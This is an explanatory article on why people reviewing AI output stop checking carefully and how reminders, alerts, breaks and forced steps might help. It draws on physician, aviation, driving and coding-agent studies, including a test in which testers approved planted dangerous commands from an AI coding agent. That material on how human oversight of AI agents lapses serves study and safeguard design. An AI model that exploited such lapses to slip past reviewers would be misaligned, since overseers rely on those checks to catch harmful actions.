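# Reminders and alerts that keep people vigilant when they review AI output

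## Why people who check AI output stop looking closely

In AI-assisted review, a person accepts, corrects or rejects items that an AI system has produced or scored. Examples include a doctor approving drafted replies to patients, a programmer merging code from an AI agent and a lawyer signing a machine-drafted brief. Organisations use human reviewers to catch the AI's mistakes before they do harm. The European Union's AI Act treats human oversight as a main safeguard for high-risk systems and, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, requires that overseers be able to stay alert to their own over-reliance on AI.

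When an AI system is usually right, the people who check its output tend to check less over time. Software makers and employers try to counter this with reminders, which appear at intervals, and alerts, which appear when something about the work looks suspicious. Whether these prompts keep reviewers attentive, especially after the AI makes one noticeable mistake early on and then goes back to being right, depends partly on why their attention lapses.

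### Twenty doctors and four wrong drafts

In 2025 Biro and colleagues published a simulation in *npj Digital Medicine* in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients. They gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 messages each, like those patients send through a clinic's website, and each message came with a drafted reply. The physicians could edit a reply or leave it alone before "sending" it. Four of the drafts were wrong. One misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed the urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

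In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and on average a physician missed two thirds of them. Only one physician corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each wrong draft unchanged. Together, these figures mean that at least four physicians per wrong draft edited the reply but left the error in, so editing a draft is evidently not the same as checking it. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

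The experiment was small. All the physicians worked from AI drafts, so it cannot show how many mistakes they would have made writing the replies themselves. Because the main results are totals for the whole task, they also do not show whether anyone grew less careful between the first message and the eighteenth. Four of the 18 drafts were wrong, and that 22% error rate is probably far higher than a clinic would tolerate in daily use.

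In a more ordinary setting, a reviewer might see 200 AI drafts in a shift, 4 of them wrong. Her catch rate is the share of wrong drafts that she stops. If it matched the physicians' rate of about one third, she would stop one or two of the four. Her overall accuracy would still look excellent, because even approving every draft unread would make her right about 196 of the 200, or 98%. If the errors fall at random, about 40 correct drafts separate one wrong draft from the next on average, and in roughly one shift out of three at least one of the four appears among the first twenty. If she notices it, or a colleague tells her about it, she has had an early error, and what matters then is how she reviews the remaining 180 or so drafts.

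### Four ways of missing an error

The oldest research on this problem began with British airmen in the Second World War, who watched radar screens for German submarines on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay. The longer they watched, the more submarine blips they missed, although they were well trained and had strong reasons to try. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He built a laboratory version of the task called the clock test. Observers watched a pointer move round a blank face in regular steps and reported its occasional double jumps. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more gradually over the rest of a two-hour watch. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement: people get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them.

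An observer can miss a signal because she did not perceive it, or because she perceived something but did not think it worth reporting. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let H be the share of real signals that she reports and F the share of harmless events that she reports by mistake, and let z convert a share into its position on the standard normal curve. Her sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F). Her criterion, the amount of evidence she needs before reporting a signal, is commonly measured as c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. An observer with H at 80% and F at 20% has a d′ of about 1.7 and a neutral criterion of 0. If she becomes more cautious and F drops to 5% while d′ stays the same, she reports only about half of the real signals, though she perceives them as well as before.

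The National Academies chapter attributes much of the decrement to this kind of shift in criterion, perhaps because observers learn how rarely a signal comes, and finds true losses of sensitivity mainly in very demanding tasks. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reviews newer work that points to the criterion and to momentary lapses of attention. It says that researchers agree less about sensitivity and that the field still lacks a unified theory. Someone reading drafts with a stricter criterion would find a sentence odd but let it go.

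Automation complacency, by contrast, occurs only with automated systems. It means checking a system less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Checking less is sometimes sensible, so a reviewer who skims appointment confirmations in order to read dosage advice twice is not being complacent. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools, several of whom said they deliberately rationed their checking in this way. One described something closer to complacency: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

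In a classic 1993 experiment, described in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017), Parasuraman and colleagues gave people with no pilot training a simplified flight simulator and three jobs: a tracking task, fuel management, and watching the engine systems for faults. People who watched the engines by hand caught over 70% of the faults. When automation took over the watching and people had to catch the faults it missed while doing the other two jobs, their detection rate dropped substantially. It did not drop this way when they had no other jobs. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey built on results like these. They attribute complacency to several tasks competing for a person's attention, which leaves too little for the reliable machine. They found it in experts as well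 as novices, and simple practice did not remove it.

Automation bias is following a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. A person may act on a wrong suggestion, or fail to act because the machine raised no flag. Parasuraman and Manzey treated automation bias and complacency as overlapping, with attention central to both, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent the bias. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, reports that researchers still disagree about whether the two are separate, and itself uses the terms interchangeably. The distinction is useful in review because a complacent reviewer of a medical draft never opens the patient's record, whereas a reviewer with automation bias may see that the record gives a different dose and still go with the draft.

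Romeo and Conti also cite earlier reviews relevant to the 1993 result. These reviews found automation bias in people with only one task, and found that the bias grows with the effort needed for checking. A reviewer with nothing else to do may therefore still be prone to automation bias if each draft is laborious to check.

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Wolfe and colleagues first measured it in visual search, where misses rose from 7% to 30% as the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Targets are also rare in North American breast screening, which finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women. The effect resembles Mackworth's finding, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that signals in vigilance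 experiments come and go, whereas a radiologist's image stays on the screen until she moves on. An AI draft also stays on the screen, so a reviewer who misses an error in it has usually chosen how long to look.

The vigilance decrement comes from time on task. The low-prevalence effect comes from the rarity of errors, so it can appear in the first hour of a shift. Complacency grows out of the machine's good record, and automation bias comes from seeing the machine's answer before forming one's own. A reviewer who spends hours checking 200 complete drafts, 98% of them correct, is exposed to all four. Which cause dominates affects what will help. A break may restore a tired reviewer, for example, but it won't make errors more common in the drafts she checks afterward.

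Biro and colleagues suggested that the mostly correct drafts had encouraged complacency and perhaps a vigilance decrement, but they did not separate the two causes. Eighteen messages is a short task for a vigilance decrement to develop in, and complacency or automation bias fits the result at least as well.

### Reminders, alerts, checklists and forced steps

Prompts differ in when they appear and in how much they demand. The examples below all belong to the same 200-draft desk.

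| Prompt | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic reminder | A prompt that appears after a set time or number of items, whatever the item contains | After every 25th draft a banner reads "Reread the patient's message before you approve" |
| Conditional alert | A prompt that appears only when a stated condition holds | A warning appears once the reviewer has approved ten drafts in a row in under five seconds each |
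| Checklist | A fixed list of points that the reviewer goes through | A card beside the screen lists medicine, dose, urgent symptoms and current guidance |
| Forced step | An action that the interface requires before approval is possible | The approve button stays grey until the reviewer types in the medicine named in the patient's record |

Researchers call a forced step a cognitive forcing function. Designers often combine these prompts. For example, a banner on the 25th draft may open a checklist, or a fast run of approvals may trigger a forced step.

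To override an alert is to dismiss it without acting on it. An alert's positive predictive value is the share of its appearances that point to a real problem. For example, if a warning appears 20 times in a shift and 2 of the flagged drafts are wrong, the value is 10%. Habituation is the weakening of a response to a signal because the signal repeats. Alarm fatigue, or alert fatigue, means responding more slowly, less often or more automatically after many alerts that needed no action. A planted error is a known mistake that a supervisor puts into the queue to measure or train the reviewer.

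### Evidence from cockpits and hospitals

Few researchers have tested reminders and alerts on people who review AI output. Most of the measurements come from aviation and hospitals, where people have long worked with autopilots, computer warnings and bedside alarms. These settings closely resemble AI review in some respects. Gouraud and colleagues cite a study of American aviation incident reports in which 77% of the incidents with suspected over-reliance on automation involved a probable vigilance failure. They also describe the crash of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 whose crew, preoccupied with a red light in the cockpit, did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the plane was slowly descending. Designers of alerts should therefore consider that drawing attention to one thing takes it away from another.

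Reviewing AI output differs from flying in that fluent text gives no outward sign of failure. Dissanayake and colleagues tested this with 36 programmers who used an AI coding agent on a series of short tasks. When the agent's code failed an automatic check, with a comment explaining the problem, the programmers readily spotted the failure. When the code was wrong but passed the check, they fixed only 28 of 71 defects. They were usually confident when they missed one, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases. The participants were young and mostly of intermediate skill, and the more proficient ones did better, so experienced staff might miss fewer defects. Reviewers of prose get even less help, because prose has no automatic check to fail. Mitchell and colleagues describe studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

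Reviewers also often have nothing independent to check the output against. A pilot who doubts the autopilot can read the altimeter, and a reviewer who doubts a medicine's name can look in the patient's record, but much of what an AI writes has no single correct version. Omissions are even harder to check. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes this problem in legal drafting. A lawyer can look up an invented citation in a legal database, but nothing in a draft points to a controlling case it leaves out, so the lawyer can find the gap only by redoing the research. At the 200-draft desk, that would mean answering the patient's message from scratch, which is the work the AI was meant to save.

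On present evidence, a second AI is poor at catching omissions in AI output. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested language models as checkers of AI-written clinical notes, where published audits attribute 54% to 86% of all errors to omission. They gave each checker a flawed note and a correct version of the same note, then measured how often it scored the flawed one lower. A rate of 0.5 is no better than chance. Across eight designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was something added or altered, and 0.50 to 0.63 when something was missing. The checkers did better on omissions, though still poorly, when they first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note.

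People may not share this blindness to omissions. Fox and colleagues note that the physicians in Biro's experiment caught omissions about as often as plain errors, though they caught few of either, and two thirds of the wrong drafts got through. In this kind of review, a conditional alert can't detect errors directly. It can respond only to signs that tend to accompany a wrong draft or a careless approval, such as low confidence on the AI's part or haste on the reviewer's.

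## How checking declines over a session and what an early error changes

How often reviewers need a prompt depends partly on how quickly their checking declines. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large test of this in people overseeing an AI agent. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it asks permission before it acts. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. In auto mode, an automated classifier blocks actions that look destructive or irreversible, or that reach outside the programmer's own environment, and allows the rest without asking the programmer.

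### One dangerous command among many safe ones

To compare the classifier with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran because the researchers changed only the prompt's text.

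The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and testers stopped only six that it let through. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more ordinary prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

That is a steep proportional fall, but it accounts for few of the misses. If every tester had been as careful as the early ones, they would have stopped about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143 and still approved more than 870. Even a reminder that fully restored early-session attention would have left five out of six of them approved.

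Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people at different points in a session and does not track any one person's decline. Anthropic does not report the size of either group or say whether it swapped in the command at a random point. Testers who approve quickly may also get through more prompts, so some of the difference may reflect who they were rather than how long they had been reviewing.

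Anthropic also had a stake in the result, since it was arguing for its own replacement for human approval. The testers were working on code that was not theirs, in a place where a bad command could do no damage, so they may have cared less than they would in their own work. On the other hand, the commands were clearly dangerous, and subtler ones would presumably have been approved more often. The figure is well below the one third of wrong drafts that physicians caught in Biro and colleagues' study. Reviewing was the physicians' main task, whereas the permission prompts interrupted the testers' coding, which probably explains part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

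In ordinary use, programmers approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This is weaker evidence of inattention than it looks, because most of the commands are probably safe and a perfectly attentive programmer would approve nearly all of them too. The same programmers do reject other requests, including 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. Usage figures that count people who had stopped looking at the prompts are better evidence about attention. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

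### Why some people keep checking

How quickly attention falls can depend on how steadily the automation performs. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, the flight simulator experiment that found complacency only in people with several jobs to do. For some of the 40 participants, the automation caught a constant share of the engine faults, either low or high, throughout four 30-minute sessions. For the others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the constant group caught substantially fewer of the faults the automation missed than the alternating group.

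The comparison suggests that people relax when a machine behaves predictably. An AI that gets 2% of its drafts wrong every day is much closer to the constant condition, and one error near the start of a shift does little to change that. The participants with alternating automation had a new reason to doubt it every 20 minutes.

Knowing in advance that an AI is weak can also keep people working at the task. In a 2022 working paper, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, a researcher at Harvard Business School, described an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 résumés for a software engineering job. According to HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, some recruiters worked without AI, and the others used an AI that they knew beforehand was about 99%, 85% or 75% accurate. Recruiters with the 75% AI outperformed those with the 85% AI. They also spent longer on each application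 and checked the AI's claims, while recruiters with better AI worked faster and delegated more.

Dell'Acqua did not recommend using worse AI, and few reviewers now use a tool whose weakness is so obvious. The researchers also told the recruiters in his study how accurate their AI was. A reviewer who infers accuracy from one early mistake has much less evidence, and after a run of good drafts she will tend to dismiss the mistake as a fluke.

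Whether checking declines over a session also depends on the mix of work. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman studied a machine that fails only once, which is closer to everyday use of good automation than a series of faults. One group did all three jobs in a flight simulator, another only watched the engines, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task. In the three-job and simple-task groups, more people detected the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten. The group that only watched the engines did equally well early and late.

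Checking declined both when people had too much to do and when they had too little to think about. A reviewer who only reads varied, demanding drafts might check more consistently over half an hour than one who reads them between phone calls. The decline also means that people are more likely to catch an early error than an identical late one, at least in these two kinds of work.

Whether detection slows over a session also depends on the kind of error. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had 40 university students watch a simulated radar screen showing 16 aircraft for two hours. When an aircraft's altitude changed to three Xs, students spotted it as quickly at the end of the session as at the start. They were also asked to find pairs of aircraft on the same flight path at the same altitude, which they could do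 only by comparing the numbers. Students without a computer aid took an average of 19.8 seconds to find such a pair in the first hour and 30.4 seconds in the second.

Reviewers can spot an AI draft that breaks off mid-sentence just by looking at it, like the three Xs. Out-of-date vaccination advice is more like the matching altitudes, because reviewers can spot it only by comparing the draft with current advice. Long sessions are therefore likely to do the most harm to the checks that AI review most depends on.

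Some of the checking that disappears was unnecessary. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), engineering students looked after a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis, and the students could open gauges to verify it before they ordered a repair. In the first of two experiments, the 42 students who worked with the aid opened fewer of the useful but inessential gauges over time, but kept opening about 93.5% of the ones they needed.

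The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses before its first wrong one. Of the 42 students, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those had opened every gauge they needed to see that it was wrong. Those 11 spent no longer on each reading than usual, whereas the students who caught the mistake slowed down. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". An attention check that counted clicks or opened records would have passed these students.

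### The rest of the session after an early error

Half of the students at the radar screen had a computer aid that flagged aircraft at matching altitudes. Thackray and Touchstone programmed the aid to miss two conflicts, one about 15 minutes into the two-hour session and the other in the last 10 to 15 minutes. They expected students to rely on the aid more as time passed, and so to do worse when it failed the second time than the first.

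At the early failure, students with the aid took 28.2 seconds to see the conflict, while students without it took 14.1 seconds. At the late failure, the times were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, and the difference was no longer significant. The gap closed because the unaided students slowed down. Every student found the early conflict, but five of the 20 aided students and four of the 20 unaided students missed the late one.

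This is weak evidence that one early error keeps people alert. A quarter of the students who noticed the aid's early failure missed another less than two hours later. The unaided students missed nearly as many, so the cause is more likely two hours of monitoring than reliance on the aid. Thackray and Touchstone suggested that the aided students kept up their effort because they saw themselves as the backup. The early failure may also have helped, but every aided student experienced it, so there is no aided group without it for comparison.

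*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) examines what happens just after a failure, using 40 drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself on a motorway, and the drivers could watch YouTube on a tablet but remained responsible for safety. After two other drives, each driver made a 15-minute trip during which the car twice swerved hard into the next lane, for about 20 seconds each time. The swerves came roughly two and four minutes into the trip for 20 of the drivers, and after about ten and twelve minutes for the other 20. Eye-tracking glasses recorded how much the drivers looked at the tablet and at the driving, and the drivers rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7 eight times per trip.

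In the early-failure group, drivers watched the road more when the car failed. This extra watching faded as fast as it had risen, though the researchers had expected a slow decline. By the end of the trip, the drivers showed no statistically detectable increase in monitoring compared with the beginning. Trust also dropped sharply, but it was already rising again ten seconds after the second swerve ended. It recovered fully, though the recovery took longer than the drop.

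So the extra attention lasted for some part of the remaining eleven minutes. The evidence is limited because the monitoring analysis covers 19 drivers, and none of the 40 drivers made the third trip without a failure. A swerve also differs from an error in AI output because the driver can see when the car is back in its lane and can reasonably return to the video. A reviewer who finds a wrong dose in draft 12 cannot see whether the AI has gone back to normal.

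In an earlier drive in the same experiment, drivers faced heavy rain, four slight swerves spread along the route and a threat to half of their pay. They spent 27% of that drive looking at the tablet, against 42% of a sunny drive with no swerves. This hints that at least one of these conditions helps sustain attention, but all three changed at once, so it is unclear which mattered. The finding fits the 1993 result, in which people who met repeated changes in the automation kept checking.

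Comparing early and late failures helps show whether a scheme should treat a first-hour error as special. Trust fell by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, but the difference was not significant. With 20 drivers in each group and wide variation between them, the data would also fit a true difference of ten percentage points in either direction. Some earlier researchers had found early failures more damaging, and others late ones. Ebinger and colleagues attribute this disagreement to how trust was measured. A questionnaire at the end of a session measures trust soon after a late failure, which makes late failures look worse. Adding up ratings over a whole session makes early failures look worse, because part of the slow recovery after a late failure happens after the session ends.

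If they are right, an early error shakes a reviewer no more than a late one does, but more of the session follows it.

### An early failure whose effect lasted

The strongest evidence against a quick fade comes from the second spacecraft experiment by Manzey and colleagues, with 88 engineering students. Half of them got a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start. The aid was then right 5 or 20 times in a row before it gave the wrong diagnosis that served as the test.

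In the longer run of four 30-minute blocks, students who saw the aid fail early lost much of their trust in it. Their trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but their ratings stayed below those of students who had seen no failure. Their checking did not decline significantly from block to block, even as their trust recovered. Over the two hours they opened 97.4% of the necessary gauges, against 92.0% in the group without an early failure.

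Students with an early failure were also less likely to follow the final wrong diagnosis. Two of 44 did, compared with nine of the 44 without one. The breakdown by length of session makes it look less certain that the benefit lasts.

| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No early failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Early failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

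After 5 correct diagnoses, the early failure made a clear difference. After 20, the groups differed by one student. These numbers are too small to show that the protection wore off, and Manzey and colleagues found no significant effect of session length. But the evidence that the benefit lasts two hours is mostly about which gauges people opened, with very little about whether they caught errors, and the same researchers found that people can open a gauge without taking in the reading.

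Checking persisted with the spacecraft aid because the students had practised verifying diagnoses, and each diagnosis was a separate decision with a known set of gauges to open. The aid also produced output only about five times in half an hour, which left ample time for each check. Checking collapsed in the driving simulator because the drivers were free to watch videos, and every glance at the road interrupted their viewing. Reviewing AI drafts resembles the spacecraft task in that it consists of separate decisions with records to consult, but it resembles the driving in that checking delays something else, usually the next draft. With 200 drafts to clear, the drivers' pattern seems the safer one to plan for.

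The relationship between trust and checking also differed between the two experiments. The drivers' monitoring returned to normal while their trust was still recovering, but the students kept up their extra checking after their trust had recovered. An alert that waits for a reviewer's stated trust to rise could come too late in the first setting and unnecessarily in the second.

Some people keep using automation after it fails. *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review of research on complacency (Gawron, 2019), describes experiments by Riley in which students could hand a simple sorting task to an automated system. The proportion of students using the system did not fall after it failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using it the whole time it was failing. Relying on a machine is different from failing to check it, but a prompting scheme will not work for every reviewer if it depends on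 them becoming more careful after an error.

### Errors caught, errors reported later and errors nobody finds

An early error may be one the reviewer catches herself, one she hears about afterwards, or one she never learns of.

The experiments above deal mostly with errors that people catch or can't help noticing. Every student at the radar screen found the first missed conflict, and drivers could see for themselves that the car had left its lane. In the spacecraft simulation, a student who followed the wrong diagnosis soon found out, because the warning light stayed red until someone ordered the right repair. The early-failure group there probably included both students who caught the error themselves and students who learned of it from the light, so its results can't separate the two.

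Hearing about a failure from someone else can work if the person has experienced that failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students on a version of the spacecraft task. All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check. For half of them, the aid also gave no alarm for two of the ten faults in training. After each 20-minute training unit, the experimenter told the students how well they had detected the faults, so they learned about any they had overlooked.

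In the 100-minute session that followed, the aid gave nine correct alarms and then missed a fault. Among the students who had only heard a warning, 80% overlooked it, compared with 18% of those who had experienced such failures in training. When the aid missed another fault, three faults later, 22% of the warned students and 18% of the trained students overlooked it. After one real failure, the warned students were apparently about as likely to catch the next as the trained students were. Each group had only about a dozen people, so the percentages are imprecise, but the first difference is large.

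The lesson did not carry over to other kinds of error. At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, in roughly equal numbers from both groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that found the reverse pattern. People who were given wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards but did not watch more closely for faults the aid had failed to announce.

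This suggests that when people review AI output, the content of feedback matters as much as whether they receive it. A reviewer who learns that the AI misspelled a medicine may check medicine names more carefully but look no harder for missing symptoms. None of these experiments covers the most common situation, in which a colleague tells a reviewer in the middle of a shift about a mistake she approved an hour or two earlier.

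There is least evidence about errors that nobody finds, though they are probably common. More than 900 of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, and no harm followed. Most of the physicians in Biro's study also trusted the AI afterward.

Manzey and colleagues offer a reason why an undiscovered error may be worse for attention than no error. In their account, each correct answer from a machine adds a little trust, which in time reduces the effort people put into checking. If nothing bad follows, the reduced effort seems justified and the habit grows. An error the reviewer misses looks to her like a correct answer, so it strengthens the habit. This is an inference from their model, and their experiment did not test it because the red light revealed every mistake.

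At the 200-draft desk, about one shift in three has an early error. A reviewer who catches a third of all errors will catch an early one in roughly one shift in eight. In another one shift in five, she misses an early error and carries on as before.

### When to prompt after an early error

A reviewer who has just caught an error is already looking hard, so a prompt is more useful once that extra attention has faded. How long that takes is uncertain. Reviewing 200 drafts over an eight-hour shift means one every 2.4 minutes. The reviewer's extra care would cover at most the next four or five drafts if it faded as quickly as the drivers' did, but about 50 if it lasted as long as the students' extra gauge-reading. The next wrong draft is on average about 40 drafts away, or a little over an hour and a half.

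Prompting a reviewer too late is worse than prompting her too early. If her extra care after an error lasts two hours, a prompt after ten drafts is a small nuisance. If it lasts only ten minutes and no prompt comes, she will be back to her usual habits when the next wrong draft arrives. A reasonable starting point is to give the first prompt five to ten drafts after a known error, though nobody has tested that interval on people who review AI output.

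The software can't time prompts from an error the reviewer never learns about, so on shifts when this happens, prompts have to come whether or not anyone has reported a mistake. The organisation can make such shifts rarer by telling reviewers about errors found later, showing them the draft and the correction, and by planting known errors and revealing them after approval. If a pharmacist phones at eleven about a wrong dose that went out at nine, the software should time the next prompt from eleven, because that is when the reviewer's attention will have jumped.

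## Setting periodic reminders

A periodic reminder contains no information about the draft, so it can help only by changing how the reviewer reads. Researchers have tested this idea mostly on people with brain injuries, and less often on students and drivers.

### How a prompt can help without pointing to the problem

People can remember what they are supposed to be doing and still stop doing it, which psychologists call goal neglect. After reading 60 correct drafts in a row, a reviewer could still explain that her job is to catch wrong ones, but she may only be trying to clear the queue. A content-free cue is a signal, such as a tone, whose only meaning is what the person has learned to associate with it. In theory, it interrupts the routine and brings the goal back to mind. It might help a reviewer who knows the current vaccination advice but has stopped comparing drafts with it, though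 it won't help one who doesn't know that the advice has changed.

Manly, Hawkins and colleagues (2002), in *Rehabilitation of executive function*, tested reminders with ten brain-injured patients. In their "Hotel" test, the patients had 15 minutes to do some of each of five tasks that would take more than an hour to finish. Without reminders, they did significantly worse than volunteers of similar age and IQ, often because they stuck with one task and neglected the others. The patients improved significantly when the researchers played tones to interrupt them and prompt them to think about the overall goal. With the tones, they no longer differed significantly from the volunteers on important measures, though a real difference could easily go undetected with only ten patients.

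The patients' typical mistake was staying too long on one thing, whereas a careless reviewer moves on too fast. The Sustained Attention to Response Task is closer to the reviewer's problem. Digits flash up about once a second, and people press a key for every digit except 3. Because 3s are rare, the pressing becomes automatic and people press for them too, much as a reviewer might approve a wrong draft after many correct ones. In *An electronic knot in the handkerchief*, Manly, Heutink and colleagues (2004) gave the task to seven stroke patients who had trouble maintaining attention. The patients were significantly more accurate when they heard occasional tones, even though the tones didn't indicate when a 3 was coming.

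Another experiment suggested that the improvement did not depend on people working more slowly overall. People paused briefly after each tone, and Manly and colleagues speculated that the pause broke the automatic rhythm and let people work more attentively.

The effect is harder to find in healthy people. O'Connor, Robertson and Levine (2011), in *The Prosthetics of Vigilant Attention*, had ten healthy adults do the digit task in a brain scanner, with tones every 8 to 12 seconds in some blocks. They told the participants that the tones were reminders to focus. The tones made no significant difference to the number of errors. Responses slowed briefly, from 345 milliseconds just before a tone to 367 just after. Activity in part of the right prefrontal cortex fell, which the researchers took as a sign that participants relied partly on the tones to keep the goal in mind. But each block lasted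 only a minute, so the participants' attention had little time to drift, and the words "withhold 3" stayed on the screen throughout.

Gracey, Fish and colleagues tested the idea in daily life in *A randomized controlled trial of Assisted Intention Monitoring (AIM)*. They randomly assigned 74 people with brain injuries to the treatment or a control, and 59 completed the study. The treatment began with two training sessions in which people learned to link the word STOP with "stop, think, organise, plan". They then received eight "STOP" texts a day at random times for three weeks. People in the control condition got information about brain injury, a computer game and eight texts a day asking them to ignore the message.

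Participants who finished carried out 3.7 percentage points more of their daily intentions while they were getting the treatment (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 7.4). A more cautious analysis, which compared everyone by original group at the end of the first phase, found a difference of one point (interval −9 to 11). Any benefit showed up only while the messages were arriving. Gracey and colleagues left out the first week of every phase because they expected the novelty of the messages to affect it. It would be wise to do the same when testing banners on a review desk, since a good first week may reflect only that the banner is new.

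### Brief breaks and a failed test

Ariga and Lleras (2011) made a stronger claim about healthy people in *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused*. They proposed that a constant goal fades from the mind, the way people stop feeling the clothes on their skin, and that turning briefly to something else and coming back should renew it.

The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Brief diversions vastly improve focus, researchers find* describes an experiment in which 84 people in four groups did a repetitive computer task for 50 minutes. One group worked straight through. Two groups memorised four digits beforehand and were told to respond if one appeared during the task, but digits appeared for only one of these groups, twice. The fourth group saw the digits but was told to ignore them. Performance fell over time in every group except the one that responded to the digits.

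Interrupting people twice in 50 minutes would be a very easy remedy. The result also suggests that interruptions people can ignore don't help, so a banner that appears and disappears probably wouldn't either.

Helton and Russell (2012), in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*, tested the same idea on 498 people, about six times as many. During a visual vigilance task, some participants switched briefly to another task, some received content-free cues, and others did comparable work without either. All groups slowed down and got worse at telling targets from non-targets to the same extent, and they did not differ in how much their minds wandered. A Bayesian analysis, which can measure support for the absence of an effect, gave substantial evidence that the switches and cues made no difference.

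Helton and Russell think the vigilance decrement happens because mental resources run out, and a cue can't refill them. If so, rest should help, and they tested that in *Rest is best* (2015). In the first of two experiments, 266 students watched for ovals that appeared slightly further from the centre of a screen than usual. Partway through, some rested for about 1.8 minutes with regular messages showing how much time was left, some watched for a letter instead, and the others carried on. They scored the students' sensitivity on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

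| During the interruption | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after |
|---|---|---|
| Rested | 0.915 | 0.931 |
| Watched for a letter | 0.910 | 0.886 |
| Carried on | 0.908 | 0.883 |

A second experiment, with 521 students, also found the best performance after rest. The differences were small, the task in the first experiment took under five minutes, and neither experiment involved reading prose. Still, rest improved sensitivity, while switching to another watching task did not. Helton and Russell thought the messages about the remaining time mattered, because someone who doesn't know when a break will end has to keep watching for it.

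*Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering* (Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki, 2025) reports a longer test, in which 45 students did the digit task for about half an hour. At the midpoint, one group watched a three-minute film of landscapes, another did a different mental task for three minutes, and a third had no break. Accuracy fell significantly only in the group without a break. In direct comparisons with that group, the advantage of switching tasks was statistically significant, while the advantage of watching the film fell just short of significance. Mind-wandering increased in all three groups.

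For healthy people, a pause of two or three minutes has better support than a tone, though the evidence conflicts on whether a different task can replace rest. Schumann and colleagues, reviewing research on rest breaks, argue that both the theory and the methods for studying how rest restores attention are inadequate. A banner between drafts 25 and 26 is much more like a tone than a pause, so an organisation that wants the benefit of a break has to stop the queue.

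### What drivers learned from a month of reminders

Laboratory tests last minutes, so they can't show how people respond to a reminder they see every day. The best evidence on that comes from cars. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied 14 drivers who had never used partial automation and who each had a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Its Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed and following distance, but the driver must supervise it constantly.

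At the time, the car measured attention by steering. If a sensor in the wheel detected no turning force for a while, the display showed a small icon of hands on a wheel, a flashing blue light and a message asking for a slight turn. If the driver did not respond within about 15 seconds, the car began to beep. Eventually it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

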